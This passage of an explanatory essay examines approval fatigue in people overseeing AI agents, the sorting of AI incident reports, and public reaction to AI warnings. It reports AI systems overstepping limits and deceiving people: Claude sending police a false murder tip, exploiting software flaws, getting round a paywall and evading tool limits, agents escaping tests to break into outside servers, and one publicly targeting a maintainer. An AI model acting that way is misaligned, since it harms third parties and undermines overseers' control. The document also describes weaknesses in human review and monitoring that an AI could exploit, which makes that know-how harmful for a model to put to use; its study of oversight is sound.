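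Low stakes may be another reason. Deleting everything in a test environment does the tester no harm, while refusing a command might delay a paid task. Anthropic has some evidence from real work, where people had more to lose. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. People evidently approve some harmful actions in their own projects too. The comparison between the two modes is less reliable, because users chose their own mode and the safety software may have flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

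Even alert readers can also find prompts hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the command could not reveal the problem. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the prompt looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

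Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
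| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

The extra information made people better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, with sensitivity (d′) rising from about 1.3 with the simplest prompt to 1.8 with the best one. People also became more willing to refuse, as the criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.19. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from organising them was small enough to be due to chance.

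With the short description, Hossain's volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests in a session of about 20 minutes. Twelve prompts are unlikely to cause much fatigue, and the unsafe requests were not rare. Anthropic's testers approved far more, 86% of the dangerous commands, although the danger was supposed to be obvious. The prevalence effect may explain part of the gap, since the testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. But they were also busy with a coding task, while Hossain's volunteers only had to judge requests.

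*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people from outside the software industry and described every action in plain language. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who reviewed every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time and took about eight seconds per decision.

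Some of those approvals were reasonable. "Overreach" here meant only that the task didn't call for the action. For example, 88% of people who reviewed everything let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the overall figure falls to 32%. But a third of the group also let the assistant read private messages, which is harder to explain as help they wanted.

Another group in the study wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. In 56 of these cases, the participant had said before the task that the assistant should never take that action, but in 24 of them the participant approved it anyway. People in every group said they felt in control, so an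 overseer's confidence is poor evidence that the oversight works.

### What happens in ordinary use

Many reported agent failures begin before anyone reads a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had lost, damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports involved both problems.

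To replace a single word, an agent in the study needed a user's approval for a chain of commands that included checking that a file existed and searching the result. Another command, "python3 setup.py", is short and looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

Zhong and colleagues say people switched to automatic approval because answering hundreds of prompts in a session was a burden. If that is right, fatigue contributed to these failures even though no tired person made the final mistake, as in the hospital deaths that occurred after somebody had turned an alarm down. Like accident reports, though, these complaints can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

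Programmers explain their declining attention to permission prompts in several ways. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring", which could be habituation or discounting. The same person also said there were too many requests to go through, which is overload. Others blamed deadlines, which can make someone approve carelessly even on the first day.

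People probably overstate their diligence in such surveys, but 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Many therefore at least try to rank the prompts by risk. One interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, so incidents can evidently increase attention as well as reduce it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as reading secret files or using the internet. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was higher among developers aware of a security or privacy problem with agents (70%) than among those who reported no such awareness (43%).

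Hearing about incidents could produce this pattern by making people complacent, but there are other possible explanations. Heavy users both hear of more problems and answer more prompts. Wu and colleagues still found the difference after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, but they could not measure every difference between cautious and bold developers. The comparison group also had only 46 people. Still, the result counts against the assumption that awareness of incidents is enough to make people check more carefully.

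Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent produced, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, only slightly less than the 67% of other developers who did. They may expect to catch mistakes when they read the finished code, but a command that deletes a database or copies a password may leave no trace in that code.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

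Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They attribute this partly to approval fatigue, but they also think that people who hand their work to an agent get less practice at it and gradually lose the knowledge they need to recognise a bad action. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, arguing that operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as it takes over more of the work.

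Skill loss and fatigue need different remedies. A break may help a tired expert recover, but it won't help someone who no longer understands the system well enough to notice the danger. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend regular work without AI as well as breaks and task rotation.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they have not measured it. Developers may use approvals as evidence that an agent has done well and train later versions on them. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will further weaken review. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn about software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, because those approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. The loop is plausible, and alarm filters trained on tired analysts' decisions carry the same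 risk.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while a long plan is under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are reasons why adapting may be hard, but they don't show that people fail to adapt. Usage records that Wu and colleagues cite suggest that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of their attention may have moved from approval prompts to the agent's work.

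One remedy Mitchell and colleagues list is planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. An employer could treat a missed error as a sign that someone needs rest or retraining. This would measure attention directly, which a count of approvals cannot do. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is also a form of workplace surveillance.

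### Fewer and weightier decisions

Asking a reviewer to approve every action can be less safe than asking about only a few, if the reviewer's attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer who tires. Past a certain point, each extra prompt uses up attention that the reviewer will need for a dangerous action.

A rough calculation shows how much an automatic check could help. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If people review every action and perform as Anthropic's testers did, they will stop one or two of the dangerous ones. Now suppose an automatic check chooses which actions a person sees, and that it misses 17% of dangerous actions and flags 0.4% of harmless ones, the error rates Anthropic measured on real use. It will show the person about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. The person then makes about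 48 decisions instead of 10,000, and about one in six concerns a real danger. They will stop more dangerous actions than before if they refuse more than about 17% of the dangerous ones they see.

A shorter list would also leave time for more informative prompts. People spent 33 seconds on the most informative prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues. At that rate, 10,000 decisions would take 92 hours, but 48 would take less than half an hour.

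With the check, however, about two dangerous actions never reach a person. Someone careful enough to catch nine out of ten without it would therefore do worse with it. Anthropic concedes that the check is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to important systems.

It is less certain that people decide better when they have fewer decisions to make. In a third group in Yan's study, an AI model handled eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to people, including all seven that overreached. These people approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, no better than the 40.3% among people who reviewed all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, in which case a shorter list could do little to reduce fatigue. The higher share of overreaching requests also did not make people noticeably more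 suspicious. Most hospital studies of alarm reduction also leave open whether people decide better with fewer alarms.

Another approach is to let the agent work and ask the user for one decision at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and asks during the work only about sensitive files. In 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user had to spot the problem in the final review. That may be hard, since 55% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed found it difficult to review large changes or changes across several files. A final review also comes too late for harm that can't be undone, such as a leaked password.

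## How AI incident reports are collected and sorted

Staff who sort AI incident reports receive alarms much less often than a programmer supervising an agent. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, about one a day, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The security centre that Yang and colleagues measured received at least 24,000 alarms a day. One person could read everything that enters the database, so any overload would have to come from investigating the incidents or from larger streams of reports that are not public.

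### What the public databases count

The database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, and 233 in 2024. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, put the growth at 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, so the 55% rise in 2025 continued the trend. These totals can change because editors keep adding incidents from earlier years. The editors check each submission by hand, which makes the records more reliable but slower to appear. They mostly hear about prominent incidents covered by English-language media.

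The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. Its count averaged 326 a month over the six months to January 2026, when it peaked at 435. Yet *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) reports as many as 844 a month in early 2024 from the same monitor. This is probably mainly because the paper included hazards, which are problems that could lead to harm but have not yet done so. An office that accepted hazard reports might therefore have twice the work of one that didn't.

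Some of the growth must come from journalists paying more attention to AI, but the counts can't show how much. A business survey in the Stanford report gives limited and mixed evidence. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, although it should have risen if incidents had become 55% more common everywhere. But among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey would also miss scams against private individuals, which are common in the database.

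The number of minor incidents is harder to estimate. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the database's incidents by the risk classes of the EU's AI Act, with 3% in the prohibited class and 35% in "high risk". But those classes depend mainly on what a system is for, so a hiring program that made a trivial mistake would still be high risk. The Repository also uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident for 13 kinds of harm. Those ratings would be a better basis for an estimate if they are accurate.

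Of the incidents in the tracker, people caused 51% intentionally, and around half involved systems that generate video, voices or images. Only 2% happened before a system's release. Habituation is fairly specific to the repeated stimulus, so an editor tired of deepfake scams may still be startled by a report of an agent escaping its test environment. A minister who sees only a rising total of "AI incidents" can't tell that this incident is different from the others.

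### Who must report what

Public databases rely on volunteers and the press, while several laws require companies to report some incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national regulators. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Code of Practice for such models sets out how signatories should do so. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), the White House also required AI companies in October 2026 to report security incidents.

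These laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that all four of the AI Act's categories of serious incident require harm, with a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) counts as an incident only if it has led to harm such as death or injury. The only trigger they found that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls.

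A harm requirement limits how many reports officials receive, but it also keeps most early signs from them. SB 53 treats harm as catastrophic only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or if property damage exceeds $1 billion. Gomez and colleagues imagine a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users and still falls below both thresholds. The EU's rules for financial firms use lower thresholds, such as a computer failure that affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours.

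The World Health Organization requires countries to report every case of smallpox. This works because smallpox is easy to define and a single case is always alarming. A rule that developers must report every time a model behaves deceptively would be much harder to apply and probably bring in many trivial reports.

### What other industries ask for

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They classified each reporting system along seven dimensions:

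- its purpose, which may be learning or holding someone accountable
- who reports to whom
- whether it covers safety, security or rights
- how close an event must come to causing harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether reporters can stay anonymous
- what the recipient does with a report

Most of the incidents available to learn from are near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI incidents were similar, an authority that accepted only reports of harm would miss about four-fifths of them, and one that accepted only reports of major harm would miss nearly all. Wei and Heim recommend a threshold low enough to capture new hazards but not so low that the authority is inundated, though they don't specify where it should be for AI.

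Industries often run separate systems for compulsory and voluntary reports. Compulsory reports usually cover severe harm and go to a regulator. Voluntary reports can cover near misses, and the system works better if reporters don't fear punishment. American pilots and other aviation staff send voluntary reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them to penalise anyone. NASA has received more than two million since 1975, an average of over 40,000 a year, and the programme has identified hazards that no other source revealed. A reporting system can therefore be useful even if it receives many reports and most are minor, although the total doesn't show how many serious reports the staff overlooked.

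The railways copied this model with much less success, as only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the model would transfer easily to AI, because developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details.

Vague reporting rules cause trouble whatever the threshold. American carmakers told regulators that certain defects weren't safety problems, and one company later recalled cars for the same defects. Some states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, so companies did not report thefts of encrypted data even when the thieves also took the key. The exemption worked much like an overly broad suppression rule. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

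### Incidents that the criteria miss

Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor asks whether AI was a cause and whether the law excludes that kind of incident. A few dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a developer losing control of a model, call for escalation even if no harm has occurred. Otherwise, the assessor considers whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders, and whether it has done irreversible damage in other countries. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a wider weakness.

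In April 2026 they applied these criteria to ten incidents. Five warranted escalation, two a lesser alert, and three no international response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code.

Harm that builds up from many small events was harder to catch. The chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A single image or conversation would have fallen below the severity threshold, so these cases met the criteria only as groups of events with a common cause. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a working rule for grouping events this way. Even when grouped, neither case reached level four on the five-level severity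 scale for any one kind of harm, so escalating them seems to have required judgement beyond the scale.

The ChatGPT case also had no clear beginning or end, so an alarm for it would either sound constantly, and soon mean nothing, or never sound. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level for such harms and escalating only when the rate rises unusually, as banks do with fraud losses. This would prevent a constant alarm, but if officials kept updating the normal level, a slow rise might never trigger an alarm.

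One of the three discarded incidents was an alleged failure to act on an alarm. OpenAI's systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The criteria excluded the case because AI had not caused the shooting. Criteria limited to what an AI system caused will leave out such cases, which would be especially useful for studying alarm fatigue among AI overseers.

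The test can reveal misses but not false alarms, because all ten incidents were notable enough to attract attention. Nobody ran the criteria on a few hundred ordinary reports to see how many trivial ones would qualify.

### Which reports to read first

Cebrian and colleagues simulated a supervisor who received an average of 42 reports a month (25 from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and five from experts) and could handle about half of the work. They ran the simulation 100 times for each of four rules for choosing which reports to investigate.

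| Rule for choosing reports | Average potential damage per report handled (arbitrary units) | Average cost of handling a report |
|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 |
| At random | 205 | 8.2 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 |
| High priority, with a mix of risk types | 458 | 9.7 |

In a simulation, reading reports by priority rather than in order of arrival roughly tripled the potential damage addressed per report handled. But the simulated supervisor knew how dangerous each problem was when the report arrived, which real officials would have to guess.

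Cebrian and colleagues then let the supervisor's choices affect later reports. People reported more if the supervisor handled a larger share of their reports than they expected, and less if the share was smaller. Problems became rarer when the supervisor dealt with them and returned when the supervisor neglected them. Under these assumptions, experts reported more and ordinary users reported less. Security and alignment problems declined, while the problems users had complained about came back.

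This result follows largely from the assumptions, so it shows only what could happen. Some evidence for it comes from the railways, where a few companies left the voluntary programme because they thought it was ineffective. If that happened with AI reports, an office could miss a serious signal because the person who saw it had given up reporting. The simulation may understate this danger, because it assumes that ordinary users never report alignment problems. Yet in one incident that Gomez and colleagues examined, an AI agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and the maintainer would have been an obvious person to report it.

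The simulated supervisor can be overloaded but never gets tired or learns to distrust a source. None of these studies by Gomez, Cebrian, Wei and their colleagues measured fatigue among officials who receive AI reports. An authority could test for it by planting a realistic report of a serious incident among the real ones, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and checking whether staff passed it on.

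### The false tip in Philadelphia

The false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police shows how an incident can go unnoticed without alarm fatigue. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the webpage contained no description.

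The tip entered the police website's records on July 18, but the email notifying the police went to spam. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on October 7 and published its report two days later. The police learned of the tip 81 days after it was recorded, and 72 of those days passed before Anthropic noticed it.

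The police had not seen the tip because their spam filter caught it. That helped them in this case, since the tip was false, but it also removed their only chance of noticing the incident. Even a detective who read the tip would have had little reason to suspect an AI system. Anthropic had the evidence in its logs, but someone had to review them to notice the incident.

The reporting laws would probably not have helped, because the tip caused no serious harm and the model had deceived the police rather than its developer. The fifteen-day deadlines also start when a company learns of an incident, so Anthropic would have met one by telling the authorities after nine days. Such deadlines limit delay in disclosure but give a company no reason to search its logs sooner.

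Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. They then ran a simple scan of about 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

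Reading the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would have taken people about 1.5 million hours. Reviewers inside AI companies may therefore face far more alarms than any public database contains, and they must rely on another AI model to discard nearly all of them. This carries the same risk as the automatic filters in security centres.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports the false tip alongside other cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, got around a paywall or evaded limits on a web tool. The company judged that all of them had "minimal real-world impact". According to Fortune, it saw a pattern in most of them of Claude working around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. In response, the company changed its training and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could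 confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. At least in this case, a group of minor incidents led the company to take more precautions, though it was also facing public criticism by then.

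## How the public and governments have reacted to AI incidents and warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Neither company knew of the breach at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). Days later Anthropic announced that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) notes that some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests.

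The most prominent warnings followed in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the danger of human extinction from AI. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next ten years at more than 10%. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry needed to slow down. According to ABC News, he warned that without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months.

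By then the public had heard warnings about AI for years, and the main public database was recording about one incident a day. If alarm fatigue affects whole populations and governments, their reactions to this news should have shown signs of it.

### The dispute over crying wolf

Some people in AI safety think every exaggerated claim about a weak system reduces the field's credibility, so its warnings may not be believed when a dangerous system arrives. They would like researchers to publicise fewer but more convincing demonstrations of risk.

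Jones thinks technology executives have been wasting the public's limited attention to warnings for years. He calls their warnings "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful a product is, and complains that journalists repeat round numbers such as Hubinger's 10% without asking for evidence. The executives warned of mass job losses, imminent danger and loss of control, he writes, and none of it has happened. He also cites older predictions that failed, including Bill Gates's in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years and Elon Musk's fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten.

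The spam and Mars predictions were promises, so they are a reason to distrust technology executives' forecasts but not evidence that anyone raised a false alarm about AI. Jones takes seriously the possibility that a rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and he thinks exaggeration makes it harder for the public to take it seriously. This is the cry-wolf worry, but he offers no measurements to support it.

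Serazio, a professor of communication, compares Coxon's plea with an open letter of March 2023, signed by Musk among others, that called for an immediate halt to the development of more powerful AI systems. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere, and even correct, and still work as advertising, because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation can presumably also handle everyday tasks such as answering email. OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping to sell shares to the public at the time. People who suspect a sales pitch have a reason to discount the warning, whether or not the danger is real.

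Defenders of the warnings say that critics rarely cite a specific prediction that failed. The 2023 letter gave no date for a disaster. People can propose regulating models above a certain size without predicting that the next one will be catastrophic, just as governments can set a speed limit without predicting a crash. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2023 that AI would be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so his prediction can't be called wrong until 2043. But not all the warnings have been accurate. At least one policy group proposed strict controls on models that it thought might threaten humanity, and set the threshold at a level of computing power that released models had already passed.

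The defenders seem mostly right about what people predicted, but listeners who can't check a warning may judge the speaker's motives instead.

Amodei's warning is easier to check because it specifies a period, but it is also conditional. If companies do spend more time on safeguards and no swarm appears, the warning may have worked and still look false. Israel's alert in May 1973 posed the same difficulty. The Y2K bug, a fault in how old software stored dates, is a similar case. Programmers spent years fixing it, little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people now remember it as a needless panic.

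### Incidents that people don't recognise as warnings

*The Lemoine Effect* predicts that people will dismiss a serious sign because they were right to dismiss an earlier, weaker version of it. Its fullest example is machine consciousness. Science fiction long treated a machine's claim to have feelings as a turning point. Then chatbots trained on human writing began to make that claim, and companies instructed their models not to. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think those models were conscious, but they complain that the claim came in a form too weak to mean much, and people got used to hearing it.

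They think the same is happening with attempts by AI systems to escape control. One of their examples is a system from the company Sakana that tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task.

The writer Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible has happened yet, people can disagree about whether an incident shows a danger or just a bug that engineers can patch. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, so people joked about the threats. Gwern compares this with the near misses of the Cold War, which some people take as proof that nuclear war was close and others find reassuring because no city was destroyed.

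People who say they will worry once there is a warning shot may be waiting for an event they haven't described and might not recognise. Some campaigners conclude that the public has to learn beforehand what an incident would mean.

When people can't tell what an incident means, they are unlikely to respond in time even to the first one, so the problem isn't fatigue. Reporting fewer incidents wouldn't make a timely response more likely, and might make it less likely by giving people fewer chances to learn. Gwern's essay also describes some fatigue, since hardly anyone was surprised by the time later models could imitate Sydney.

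### Whether concern has fallen

If the public were becoming desensitised, one would expect concern about AI to decline as incidents pile up. The longest of the available series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give these percentages for "more concerned than excited":

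| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Concern about AI jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the national figure has hardly moved since. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021. The difference in wording is unlikely to explain a jump that came a year later.

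The total stayed steady because large changes within age groups cancelled out. From 2023 to 2026 concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The fall in the older group is the only sustained one in the table, and it is the kind that desensitisation would produce. The share of that group who were more excited than concerned barely changed, from 7% in 2023 to 8% in 2026, so most of the movement was towards feeling both equally.

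Fatigue could have made people worry less, but so could three years of using AI without much trouble, which would be a sensible reason. It is also hard to see why fatigue would affect people in their fifties but not the young, who are more worried than ever.

Pew's 2026 survey took place in June, before the break-ins became public. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has figures from before and after them. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. Opinion had soured before the break-ins, and they barely changed it.

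In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society in September, up from 36% in August. Reuters reported this as a new high, but the series began only in March and the margin of error was three points, so the increase could be chance. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults later in September, in which 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, but a single poll can't show a trend. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the September warnings.

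Political loyalty may affect public worry about AI more than the number of alarms does. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals had this worry in 2023 and 61% have it now. Among conservatives, the share went from 45% to 44%. In another September poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Liberals and conservatives lived through the same incidents, so the number of incidents can't explain why their views diverged.

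YouGov's panel is open to anyone who signs up, and Roser leaves such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly biased. Pew used a random sample and asked a different question. It found a much smaller gap between the parties, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI.

Together, the polls count against the idea that the American public has stopped paying attention to AI warnings. They can't rule out that repeated warnings weakened the public's response somewhat. AI systems became far more capable over the same years, and polls can't measure whether concern would have risen further if people had heard fewer warnings beforehand.

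### What people are concerned about

Much of the concern is about work. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In Gallup's (2026), it rose from 73% to 79% in a single year. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 74% of people who were very worried about AI replacing jobs their families depend on were pessimistic about its long-term effects, compared with 35% of those who weren't worried about jobs at all. Concern in the polls could therefore rise because people are more anxious about work, even as they pay less and less attention to stories about escaped agents.

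Expectations about jobs don't fully explain concern about AI, however. Among Pew's 50-to-64-year-olds, the share expecting job losses rose slightly while general concern fell. An earlier YouGov comparison, starting from March 2025, found more people worried about AI ending the human race and fewer who expected it to cut jobs in their own industry.

In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

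The same poll bears on whether people discount warnings because they distrust the source. Of those polled, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have held both views. These people may be listening to someone else, or they may believe a company when it admits that its own product is dangerous. Either way, distrust hasn't had the effect that Jones and Serazio might lead one to expect.

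There is also little sign that the public "no longer know what to believe", as Jones puts it. The share of people who told Pew they weren't sure how AI would affect jobs was 16% in 2024 and 14% in 2026.

Many voters who think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct do not treat it as a top political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Some 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI. In January, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the year.

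Numbness may partly explain this, but voters might also leave AI off the list because they see nobody to vote for on the issue. In the poll that Labow describes, 39% said they trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Both rankings also predate the July break-ins.

Most people support specific AI policies when pollsters propose them. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good, and 13% said it would be bad. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% wanted companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. But agreeing with a pollster requires no further action, and the pollsters didn't ask what people would do after hearing a particular report. The tornado surveys give reason for caution, because people's beliefs about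 false alarms poorly predicted who took shelter.

### What one experiment can show

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments with about 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described the harm it does now, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms, which worried participants much more to begin with.

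That is evidence against Jones's claim that talk of extinction masks everyday harms, at least for a reader who has just seen such a headline. It also suggests that the public was not saturated with AI warnings, since these people had presumably seen many already and another one still affected them.

The experiments can't show whether the tenth warning has less effect than the first, because the researchers did not vary how many warnings people had already seen. They also can't show what happens when the harm in a warning doesn't seem to occur, since that takes time to become clear. The researchers measured concern, which is easier to change than behaviour.

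A proper test would take weeks, with researchers sending one group an alarming story about AI every few days and another group a single story. They could then give everyone the same serious report and count how many people write to a politician or donate part of their payment to a campaign. Some of the stories would have to turn out to be false to separate discounting from the effect of repetition. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI warnings. The closest is the three-week app store study, which used security warnings.

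### What officials did

Officials have powers that poll respondents lack, so their behaviour is more direct evidence of whether a signal leads to action. On September 29, less than three weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump met AI executives at the White House. A photograph accompanying Serazio's article shows Amodei standing by at the press briefing afterwards. In October the White House required AI companies to report security incidents.

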